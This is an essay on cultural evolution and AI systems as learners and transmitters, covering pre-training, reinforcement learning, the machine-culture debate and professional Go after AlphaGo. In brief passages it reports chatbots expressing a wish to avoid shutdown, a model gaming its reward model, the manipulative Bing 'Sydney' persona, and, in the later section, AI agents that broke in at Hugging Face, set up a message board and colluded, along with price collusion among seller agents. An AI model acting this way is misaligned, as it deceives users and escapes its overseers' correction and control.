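# Machine culture: AI systems as learners, sources and copiers in human cultural evolution

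## How culture evolves, and the two ways in which AI systems learn

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as skills, beliefs, tools, words and customs. The term also names the research field that studies this change with methods from evolutionary biology. Darwin applied natural selection to the words of a language, but the field took its present form in the 1980s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave it a mathematical framework in that decade. Its models mostly describe people and other animals. Some researchers now propose including AI systems, because these systems learn from human culture, pass it on and sometimes add a discovery that people adopt. Whether the proposal is a good one depends on who in a population makes discoveries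 and who copies them from others.

### Culture, traits and selection

Richerson and Boyd define culture roughly as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats this definition as typical of the field. A cultural trait is one unit of culture that a person can copy, such as a word, a proverb, an opening in a board game, or the practice of letting bread dough rest overnight before baking it.

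Suppose some bakers in a village rest their dough overnight and others bake it the same day. This difference is variation, the presence of different traits in one population. Transmission is the passing of a trait to another learner, as when a daughter watches her father shape a loaf or a neighbour writes down the recipe. If overnight dough makes better bread and more households adopt it each year while same-day baking dwindles, that is selection, the spread of one trait at the expense of another. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines the three terms in much this way. It adds that a trait may spread because it is useful, because it is popular or because it fits what people already do, so selection doesn't guarantee improvement. Some change involves no selection. Fashions in first names, for instance, look much like random drift.

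Transmission is also less exact than the word suggests. The Stanford entry gives the example of a guest who eats a sponge cake and later bakes a similar one without having seen the recipe. The guest may have worked out a version from general knowledge of baking, or the cake may have reminded them of a recipe they already had. Either way, the guest did not copy the original recipe step by step. Many researchers therefore say that learners reconstruct a trait, and that their shared habits of thought pull the result towards familiar forms.

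### Learning alone and learning from others

A baker can learn how long to rest dough by trying different times. This is individual learning, which means finding things out through one's own trials, observation or reasoning about the world. It uses up flour, fuel and weeks of work, and the losses are greater in other trades. *The development of human social learning across seven societies* lists time, effort and a comparatively high risk of injury or conflict among the disadvantages of exploring alone. Social learning, or copying for short, means learning from what others do, say or make. The neighbour who copies the overnight method benefits from the baker's failed batches without having to repeat them.

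In practice, individual and social learning overlap. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definitions the Stanford entry quotes, counts any learning that others influence as social, and accepts that very little human learning is free of such influence. The baker who experiments alone uses wheat that farmers bred, an oven that a mason built and an idea of what bread should be that came from other people. Individual learning differs in where the correction comes from. The baker learns that an experiment has failed when the loaf doesn't rise, whatever the rest of the village thinks.

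People who copy also inherit the original's errors, and what they copy can go out of date. A copied recipe reflects the flour and ovens in use when somebody last tested it. If the mill switches to a different wheat, the overnight method may stop working, and a household that received the recipe through a chain of copies has no warning. Somebody in the village therefore has to keep testing the recipe. *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, a modelling study, reports that learning from older and more experienced individuals is especially beneficial when the environment is fairly stable. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying that takes little effort can spread through a population without raising its average success above that of individual learners alone, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

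Copiers can do better by being choosy, and researchers call this selective social learning. Four rules come up again and again:

- **Success:** copy the baker whose loaves turn out best.
- **Prestige:** copy the baker whom people respect, even if the respect has little to do with bread.
- **Majority:** do what most households do.
- **Content:** take up what is striking in itself, whoever passes it on. A warning that a certain mould kills children will travel further than a tip about salt.

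Each rule is a substitute for testing the trait, and each works only under certain conditions. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* gives two for the majority rule: every individual must do better than chance, and they must decide independently. For example, if eleven bakers in a village each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two methods, and each tests the methods for herself, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them instead copy the eleventh, they all use the same method, and it is the better one only 60% of the time. A newcomer who only counts how many bakers use each method cannot tell whether they chose independently.

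The same paper defines conformity in the strict sense used in this field. If 70% of a group has a trait, a conformist learner adopts it with a probability above 70%. A learner who copies one group member at random would adopt it with a probability of exactly 70%, so the trait would stay equally common on average. Conformity therefore makes minority traits rarer. It can also correct copying errors, since a learner who misreads one neighbour is still drawn to what most neighbours do.

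People do not seem to apply such rules blindly. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) ran six experiments with 1,941 participants, who chose repeatedly between coloured options for a reward. In one experiment, participants could see what others had chosen. The majority's option gave the best rewards for half of them, and the minority's option did for the rest. Everyone then faced two new options with equal odds. On the first of these choices, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. The tasks were deliberately artificial, to test a theory, and were far removed from everyday social life. Still, the result suggests that people use individual learning to find out whom to copy, provided that they can see how their copying turned out.

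### How knowledge accumulates

No single person could have invented bread. Different people domesticated wheat, built mills and ovens, and learned to keep a sourdough starter alive, and each step started from what earlier people had left. Researchers call this cumulative cultural evolution and usually compare it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) lists four requirements: behaviour changes, typically because an individual discovers something; others acquire the change by social learning; the change improves performance by some measure; and the sequence repeats, so that improvements build up.

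A trick that spreads and then stays the same fails the last requirement. Mesoudi and Thornton describe an experiment by Sasaki and Biro in which homing pigeons met all four. One bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with a naive partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and continued this way for five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of single birds or fixed pairs that had flown just as often. The new birds introduced variation, while the experienced birds kept what had already worked.

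Culture evolves only if people both copy others and come up with something new, through individual learning or at least lucky mistakes. A discovery that nobody copies is lost when its discoverer dies. In the field's most influential model, by Henrich, each generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most copies come out worse than the original and a few come out better. If the population is too small, the better copies are too rare to make up for the losses, so complex skills decay.

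### Learning from text and learning from wins

Two ways of training AI systems line up with this distinction fairly well, though neither matches it exactly.

A language model is a neural network that generates text, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict human writing. The model receives a passage, such as "leave the dough to rise for an", and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the human author actually wrote. If that word was "hour", the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers repeat this over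 billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

This resembles social learning on a very large scale. Brinkmann and colleagues' definition of social learning includes learning from other individuals' products as well as their actions, and text is such a product. The penalty does not depend on whether the bread rises, so if most recipes in the training text repeat the same mistake, the model that predicts them best will repeat it too. Developers, rather than the model, choose whom it copies when they filter the training data. A perfect predictor would be an unbiased copier in the sense above. Where 70% of comparable recipes say "hour", it would give "hour" a probability of 0.7. If a user then sets the program always to print the most likely word, it will print "hour" 100% of the time, which makes the output conformist.

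Self-play, by contrast, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The program plays a board game against a copy of itself, and the rules determine who won. Training then makes the moves that did well more likely and brings the program's estimate of each position closer to how the game actually ended. The improved version plays the next round. The program doesn't need to be shown good moves. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, began with random play and knew only the rules of its games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned from human games before it turned to self-play.

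This is close to individual learning, because the program is corrected by the outcome of the game and not by any person's habits. The big difference from the baker is that each trial takes far less time and effort. Thomas Edison tested over 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb, which Brinkmann and colleagues cite to show how far human exploration can go, and a program can play through far more positions than that in a short time. But people wrote the rules of Go, and those rules happen to be a complete description of the world in which the program has to succeed, one that a computer can apply quickly, whereas no such description exists for a village bakery.

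### Current models do both

Leading language models now learn from more than prediction. The International AI Safety Report describes a second stage, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks in mathematics or programming and is rewarded for answers that pass a check. The report adds that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* states that developers now train all major general-purpose models in this way to improve their reasoning.

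*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents an early case in detail. The researchers took a model fresh from pre-training and gave it questions with known answers. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A fixed rule compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the program that the model had written against test cases. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

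A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the attempt's own reward. For simplicity, this example ignores the reward for correct formatting and gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the reasoning in the right ones more likely. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. DeepSeek's researchers left out worked solutions by people because they argued that a model that imitates human reasoning cannot surpass its examples.

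Researchers disagree about how much of this is discovery. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that such training may add little new knowledge and mainly bring out abilities that the model already had from its text. The formula gives this view some support. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Reinforcement can therefore only start on questions that the model can already sometimes answer through imitation. AlphaZero didn't need to imitate first, because a game between two equally bad players usually still has a winner.

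The method also depends on the check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the reward may be imperfect but must be reliable enough that a model trained to maximize it gets better at the real task. Even in mathematics, a crude check can reject a correct answer because of its format. *MInTRL* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the method to agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps and get their feedback from whether the task succeeded. There is usually no such test for an essay or a piece of advice. For these, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answers are preferable and used its predictions as rewards. It limited those rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the main model tended to find ways of scoring well without answering well.

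Other models can then copy what one model has learned by trial and error. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", as DeepSeek did with several smaller models. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the technique cheap and efficient, but says it cannot directly improve the best models because it requires a stronger model as the teacher.

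## The proposal to count AI systems as participants in culture

Brinkmann and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers should study copying between machines, and people's copying from machines, as part of cultural evolution. A machine copies from another machine when developers distil one model into another. People copy from machines when they take over a phrase, a recipe or a line of code from a chatbot. The article has 15 authors, including Henrich and Joel Leibo of DeepMind, and their fields include anthropology, psychology and computer science.

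"Machine culture" defines its subject as culture that machines mediate or generate. This broad definition covers both a news feed that only reorders people's posts and a program that invents a new opening in Go. The paper claims that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection at the same time. It compares this with Europe between 1300 and 1600, when Chinese gunpowder, the printing press and a new interest in classical antiquity each changed one of these processes.

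### What machines might add, pass on and select

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI systems can add variation to culture, partly because they can gather experience faster than people. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and reached a superhuman level. Because nobody can gather that much experience in a lifetime, people rely heavily on solutions they inherit, which keeps their search close to what earlier generations tried. Brinkmann and colleagues expect programs without such an inheritance to find traits that are alien to human culture. They also point to solutions that depend on models too complex for a person to devise. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, outperformed decades of work by scientists and tens of thousands of volunteers.

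Language and image models also add variation by recombining what people have already made. DALL·E, an early image generator, drew an avocado-shaped armchair on request. A model trained on the literature of two fields whose members never read each other's work might combine ideas that no person would bring together. "Machine culture" is more cautious on this point, noting that researchers still debate whether machines can produce anything relevant beyond the boundaries of human culture, and that language models, unlike AlphaGo, mainly learn to reproduce what people have written.

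As a transmitter of culture, a chatbot stores knowledge like a book and answers questions like a teacher. The authors think this could slow the loss of cultural information, and they mention projects that use language models to revive dying languages. But models handle a language badly if there is little text to train on, so a speaker of such a language who has a chatbot polish her writing may lose some of its distinctive features. Small biases also grow with repeated retelling. Machines and people have different biases, and the authors leave open whether a mixed population would keep some traits that people alone would drop or lose more at each handover between person and machine.

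The paper also predicts that some fields will pass on fewer theories. People compress knowledge into rules because they cannot learn the raw data, but a program often can. Biologists might then focus on collecting molecular measurements for the next AlphaFold and put less effort into passing on theories of how atoms interact, though people would still want theories to help them understand.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products a user sees, take part in cultural selection by influencing what people learn and from whom. They add no traits of their own. The "who to follow" feature on X, for example, disproportionately helped accounts that were already the most popular. People also select machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Customers may choose a model because it is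 cheap or easy to use. Selection also occurs when people and machines compete for the same work, such as translation.

### Documented effects and predictions

*Machine culture* lists 14 "tentative conjectures" in a table. No result could contradict three of them as worded, because they allow for opposite outcomes: image generators may draw people into creative work or crowd them out, models may amplify biases or reduce them, and recommended contacts may make chance encounters rarer or more common. Most of the others specify a direction of change, so a study could contradict them. Here are five, with the evidence the authors had in 2023.

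| Conjecture | Evidence the authors cite | What they predict beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning at great speed and scale produces solutions alien to human culture | AlphaGo's unusual moves, and better professional play afterwards | A continuing supply of machine discoveries in many fields |
| Broad knowledge produces combinations beyond human reach | Image models that join separate concepts on request | New combinations across languages and sciences |
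| Chatbots pass on documented knowledge more faithfully | Wide use by students, office workers and programmers | Less cultural loss from one generation to the next |
| Training on human feedback helps believable myths to spread | Chatbots that, with such training, increasingly endorse inflated political views or express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown | People favouring machines that tell them appealing falsehoods |
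| Selection of machine-made content becomes the main driver of cultural evolution | Early signs that models lose diversity when they train on model output | Human and machine content mixing in all future training data |

Go is the only row where the evidence shows that a machine's discovery changed what a human population does. In the other rows, it shows only that machines have some ability or that people use them. Millions of students may learn from chatbots, for example, and still get less accurate information than their textbooks would have given them.

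The authors acknowledge that it is hard to say how much an algorithm has changed a culture, because researchers need to know how the culture would have developed without it, and people have always learned with the help of tools. Researchers studying "filter bubbles", in which users see only what agrees with them, first treated ranking algorithms as the decisive cause but later found that users' own choices mattered too. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) make the proposal in stronger terms, writing that generative AI has begun to act as an independent source of innovation. Their examples are again the avocado chair and AlphaGo.

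### Selection or biased copying

There is also an older dispute about whether Darwinian terms suit culture at all. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses the Price equation to ask how much cultural change is really due to selection. The equation comes from evolutionary biology and splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

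In Nettle's example, z measures how unpredictable a singer's songs are, and w is the number of learners the singer influences. A bar marks an average, and E is the average over all singers. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if singers of less predictable songs attract more learners. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a learner's songs and the songs they learned from. If learners forget a surprising note and fill in an obvious one, this term is negative even if nobody prefers simple songs.

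Suppose two singers' songs score 10 and 6 for complexity, an average of 8. Three learners copy the first singer and one copies the second, and each learner's version scores 2 points lower than the original. The new songs score 8, 8, 8 and 4, so the average falls to 7 even though selection favoured the more complicated song. In the equation, w̄ is 2, the covariance is +2 and the last term is −4, so the average changes by (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

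Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five singers. The average complexity of the songs fell along nearly the same curve whether learners preferred simple songs, chose teachers at random and simplified by accident, or preferred virtuosos they could not quite imitate. The transmission term measures change introduced in copying. In genetics it is usually zero because DNA is copied the same way whatever it codes for, but people guess, forget and improve as they learn. Nettle concludes that nobody can infer cultural selection merely from a tradition becoming better suited to its users.

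Nettle's point about people also applies to language models. Suppose a word becomes more common after people start using chatbots. Readers may like the word and copy it, or chatbots may insert it into every text they revise, whether or not anyone likes it. Counting the word over time cannot separate these two explanations, but an experiment can. A researcher can give a model the same text a thousand times and measure how the output differs, which would be hard to do with a person.

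I don't think this objection refutes the framework, because Brinkmann and colleagues say that a trait's frequency depends on how faithfully learners transmit it as well as on selection. They also note the continuing debate about how far to take the analogy with genes. But the objection is a good reason to distrust any study in which researchers infer a preference directly from a trend.

### Large models as cultural and social technologies

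The main alternative to the proposal comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that people debating AI are wrong to treat large models (language models and their relatives for images, sound and video) as intelligent agents. In their view, a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have gathered.

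Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process of transmission itself, as writing, printing and sound recording do. Steam power had cultural effects but is not a cultural technology in this sense. The word "social" refers to institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, which condense scattered knowledge into something people can act on. A price gives a buyer the information they need about production and omits nearly everything else. Such omissions can matter. Farrell and colleagues recall that before the crisis of 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing. They regard large models as similarly incomplete summaries of human text and images. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers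 who rated the model's answers.

Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues hold that cultural technologies depend on such agents, because imitation is pointless if nobody innovates. They argue that comparing large models to print, which helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, gives more reason to think AI could be important.

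Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik had earlier distinguished imitation from innovation. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* reports their example of a language model in a world where only birds can fly. If asked for a flying machine, they say, the model would never come up with an aeroplane. They argue that to innovate, an AI system would have to intervene in the world actively and out of curiosity, as children do. So their evidence of innovation would be a working solution that the training text doesn't contain.

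Farrell and colleagues' argument implies some ways to test their view, though they set no single test. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. A model that did as well in new situations as in familiar ones would be evidence against their view, and so would a system that kept correcting its beliefs against the world and chose its own goals. They accept that such a system is possible in principle, but in March 2025 they judged existing attempts, for example in robotics, to be very far from human abilities.

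### The fear of displacement

AI systems that take part in culture might also come to dominate it. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, builds on the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways people produce, select, pass on and dispute cultural traits, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell whether it does.

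Sahoo describes three ways this could happen. Cheap, personalised AI content may leave human writers and musicians without an audience. Recommender systems may determine which ideas spread. People may also form their values in conversation with AI companions, tutors and therapists, and no longer correct those values against other people's experience. Sahoo considers this harder to resist than unemployment, because culture shapes what people want, and people whose wants have changed may not feel that anything is missing.

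That last claim is hard to test because it fits a lack of complaints as well as it fits complaints. Sahoo does propose a measure that does not rely on complaints. It is a weighted average of four scores, for human shares in production, selection and social interaction and for the diversity of AI output. The production score depends on who primarily made a work, so a novel that a person wrote around a chatbot's plot would presumably count as human. If people in a country spend 30 hours a week with other people and 10 with chatbots, the interaction score is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. The diversity score is the variety of AI-made work divided by the variety of human work, with a maximum of 1. Sahoo gives no measured values for any of these scores.

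The paper's main example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their accounts probably became training text, and researchers found they could readily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo takes this as a cultural strain that the training loop spread without people. But I think people did much of the selecting and transmitting, because users sought the persona out and reporters publicised it, while the machines supplied the variation.

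### Where "participant" and "technology" differ

Much of the disagreement is about words. Brinkmann and colleagues count a recommender system as part of machine culture although it has no goals of its own, and Farrell and colleagues would hardly deny that it affects which ideas spread. Both groups expect large models to alter transmission, and both worry that models may make culture more uniform but consider that they may fragment it instead. They are close even on innovation, because *Machine culture* already distinguished language models from AlphaGo in 2023, and the 2025 article is about large models, not Go programs. Farrell and colleagues cite *Machine culture* approvingly in their closing sentence. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite both articles for the view that AI is a distinct technology with dynamics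 of its own, and a few lines later describe the same model as both an instrument and "a new actor". Evans also co-wrote the 2025 article, so at least one researcher who holds the technology view accepts both descriptions.

Some predictions do differ, including those about where new traits come from. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that anyone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. Suppose chemists adopt a reaction that a model suggested. The model worked as a library if the trace leads to papers that already describe the reaction, but not if the reaction works and the trace finds nothing like it. The model's role is harder to classify when the trace finds all the parts but no earlier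 combination of them. Human inventors also mostly recombine existing parts, so a critic who doesn't count this as innovation in a machine should apply the same standard to people.

Another difference is that a population with machine participants could keep accumulating knowledge if people stopped making discoveries, while a library would stop improving. Nobody can run that experiment on a society, but researchers could run a small version by giving a task to a closed group of models.

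Transmission between machines is weaker evidence than it looks that AI systems participate in culture. Guilbeault and colleagues describe work by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model with some preference produced unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this material acquired the preference, even after the researchers had removed every visible reference to it. A person reading the numbers could not have noticed the preference, so could not have selected for or against it. This is certainly transmission that bypasses people, but a trait can pass between machines without being a discovery, just as a photocopier's smudges pass to the next copy.

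### Systems that learn by acting

The claim that models only pass things on fits best when they learn by predicting text. Farrell and colleagues argue that more data and computing power will not turn such models into agents. Training on tasks with checkable answers, as with DeepSeek-R1, is different from adding data or computing power. Farrell and colleagues reply that even the newer reasoning models regularly begin from a dialogue with a human user. Users do often start the work, but when a model writes a program that fails a test, the correction comes from that test, regardless of what people have written on the subject.

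I think the claim is now too strong for mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist, but it is more plausible in other fields. People still choose most of the tasks and write the tests, and researchers disagree about how much of the result is discovery.

AI agents also act on one another. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments in which language models acting as competing sellers settled on high prices without explicit agreement. They also cite the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents found one another, set up a message board and colluded to do better on very hard or impossible tasks. These arrangements arose among machines, through their actions and the results, and libraries and printing presses do nothing similar. But message boards and price-fixing are old human practices that any large body of text describes, and people had given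 the agents in the break-in their tasks. By the standards of Farrell and colleagues, the agents acted on a world and coordinated, but did not obviously choose new goals.

Han and colleagues suggest research that does not depend on either label. They ask when competition favours systems whose output is grounded in contact with the world, and when it favours systems that are merely persuasive. They propose population models in which agents differ in how well grounded, cautious or overconfident they are. They also propose experiments that vary the rewards for verification and persuasion, then measure trust and misinformation.

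## Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go is the case in *Machine culture* with the best evidence that people adopted a machine's discoveries. It is also unusually easy to study, because archives record decades of professional games move by move and a program can now score each move.

### The game and the 2016 match

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones stay where they are unless captured. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Black moves first, so White gets a few points in compensation. A much weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap.

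A Go board allows about 10^170 positions, so nobody can find the best move by checking every line of play. Players read ahead as far as they can and otherwise rely on judgement and on what earlier players worked out. Much of this knowledge concerns the corners, where games usually start. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in one corner that should leave both sides with equal chances. Joseki are cultural traits because teachers pass them on, players vary them, and professionals stop playing those that turn out to favour one side.

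In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and won four of them. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes the best-remembered move, the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than was customary so early in a game. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

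Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, takes the move as a sign that AlphaGo had gone beyond mimicking experts. A winning move that experts found absurd is indeed more likely to have come from the program's self-play than from the human games it first learned from. But the commentators' surprise shows only that the move broke with custom. Professionals could not learn from one move which of their other customs were wrong.

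### Programs that players could study at home

Lee said after the match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) opens with this remark. The five games gave Lee little way to find out, because they showed only what AlphaGo played in the positions that arose, not what it would have played in other positions or how much worse the alternatives were.

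Leela, the first open program of the new kind, came out in February 2017, eleven months after the match. A player can use such a program to set up any position, perhaps from a game she lost, and see the move it rates highest and its estimate of her chance of winning. She can also try her own move and see how the estimate changes.

This is a good reason to expect that the release mattered more than the match. The match gave professionals something to copy, but the release also let them test what they already believed. They could now check in minutes a joseki that had been refined over generations of tournament results. The player is still learning socially, because she relies on the program's evaluation rather than the result of a game, but she can ask about positions that nobody has ever demonstrated.

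The release also let young professionals without a famous teacher study with a program stronger than the world champion. The champion, who had no stronger human player to learn from, could study with it too. Almost every professional now uses AI for study, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*.

The available studies cannot cleanly separate the effect of the AlphaGo match from that of Leela's release. Shin and colleagues treat 2016 and 2017 as a single transition. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares play before and after Leela's release, so it counts the eleven months after the match as "before". If the match had already improved play, the paper's figure would understate the total effect of AI.

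### Better moves, especially early in the game

Shin and colleagues took more than 5.8 million decisions from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every decision, KataGo, a superhuman program that players can also study with, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The Decision Quality Index follows from the difference:

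DQI = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's choice would leave a player with a 52% chance and the player's own move leaves 49%, the move scores 97%.

The researchers then estimated how quality changed from year to year, allowing for differences between players. To their surprise, it hardly improved for 66 years. It then rose sharply after 2016–2017. There may have been a small exception in the 1980s, when the first ten moves seem to have got slightly better and then worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to see how good they were and abandoned them. If so, this is a small example of the cultural loss that Henrich's model describes, although the players had trouble recognising better openings, not copying them.

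Choi, Kim and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail, using 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 major games from 2015 to 2019. (The 2025 version in the *Strategic Management Journal* covers 749,190 moves.) Before Leela's release, the average professional move left a winning chance 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's move would have. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Over 20 of a player's moves, this improvement would add up to about 15 points if the opponent had not improved as well.

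Most of the gain came from avoiding bad moves. Choi and colleagues call a move an error if it lowers the player's winning chance by at least 10 percentage points compared with the player's previous move. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and their worst mistake in a game lowered their winning chance by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before. The improvement was largest early in the game.

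Everyone had access to the same programs, but young players gained much more from them than older players did. The paper gives three reasons: young professionals take more risks with new technology, have less invested in what they already know, and find it easier to absorb new methods. The second reason seems particularly apt in Go, where a professional of 50 may have spent decades on joseki that the programs now rate poorly.

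In one respect, these studies are better evidence of learning than most research on people working with AI. Choi and colleagues distinguish tools that assist people from tools that instruct them. A calculator speeds up arithmetic but may weaken a person's own ability, and the loss shows only when the person works without it. Professional players train with AI and then compete without it, so their tournament moves show what they have retained from training.

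### More new moves, but fewer openings

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more inventive. They compared the sequence of moves in each game with every earlier game in their archive and noted the first move at which the sequence became new. The Novelty Index is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first differs from all earlier games at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall as the archive grows, because there are more earlier games to repeat, but it rose sharply after the programs arrived.

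The paper links this novelty to better play. In its regression, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points after the arrival of superhuman AI, and novel moves improved by a further 0.52 points, or 1.11 in all. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before AI, so the gap narrowed to about 0.09 points.

This leaves open how much novelty contributed to the general improvement. The paper counts only one move per game as novel, the first that departs from precedent. In a game with 60 scored moves, that move would account for only about 3% of the total gain. Novelty may also have contributed indirectly, by leading to positions in which the following moves were better too, but Shin and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether AI improved the quality of play by increasing novelty.

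*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found much less variety in joseki, or standard patterns. It examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, and found 80,952 of them in 52,507 games. The five most common patterns before Leela's release quickly became obsolete. Professionals had rarely played four of the five patterns that were most common afterwards. The most popular new pattern rose from almost 0% to 18.7% of all patterns shortly after the release.

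The new patterns were also better balanced by the program's estimates, so players had some reason to change. In the best-known new opening, a player invades a corner very early at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. Teachers used to warn against this because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board.

Choi, Kang and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in two ways. The four most common patterns together had made up 8–13% of the total for 15 years, and their share rose to 37%. The second measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares of all patterns:

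HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

It rose from about 0.005, the value 200 equally common patterns would give, to 0.05, the value 20 would give. These figures lend some support to players' complaints that games now begin alike.

The change was greatest among the strongest players. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by the best-ranked tenth of players, up from about 4% in 2003, and 52.6% of those begun by the lowest-ranked tenth, up from about 2.5%. Choi, Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the programs giving a number but no reason. A strong player can work out why a sequence is good and how to continue from it, whereas a weaker one may not know what to do once it ends. Many of the strongest players are also young, so this finding and the one about age may partly concern the same people.

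The two sets of results can both be true. Shin and colleagues compare the whole board with all earlier games, while Choi, Kang and colleagues compare corners with other corners played in the same year. A player who uses this year's favourite corner sequences in an order nobody has tried before is inventive by the first measure and conventional by the second. A new opening is also novel when it first appears, but makes play more uniform once everybody adopts it.

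Professionals did not necessarily become more conformist in the strict sense of favouring whatever most others do. If a hundred players put the same position to similar programs, they will choose similar moves even if they never look at one another's games. A newcomer who counts those moves is therefore not counting independent judgements. The loss of diversity mostly means that players have stopped using inferior joseki if the programs are right, but nearly everyone will now make any mistake that the programs share.

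Competition preserves some variety. Shin Jin-seo, the Korean professional ranked first in the world, told Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that because everyone analyses opponents with AI, he also prepares so that others cannot analyse him. A surprising move has value simply because the opponent has not studied it. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare in the same way. At least some of the thinking has therefore moved from the opening to the middle of the game.

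### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's nickname, "Shin-telligence", refers to how closely his play resembles a program's. According to press reports, 37.5% of his moves match an AI's first choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how other players score on the same test. In the data of Shin and colleagues, about 40% of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, but they looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. The share depends on the stage of the game, the program and its settings.

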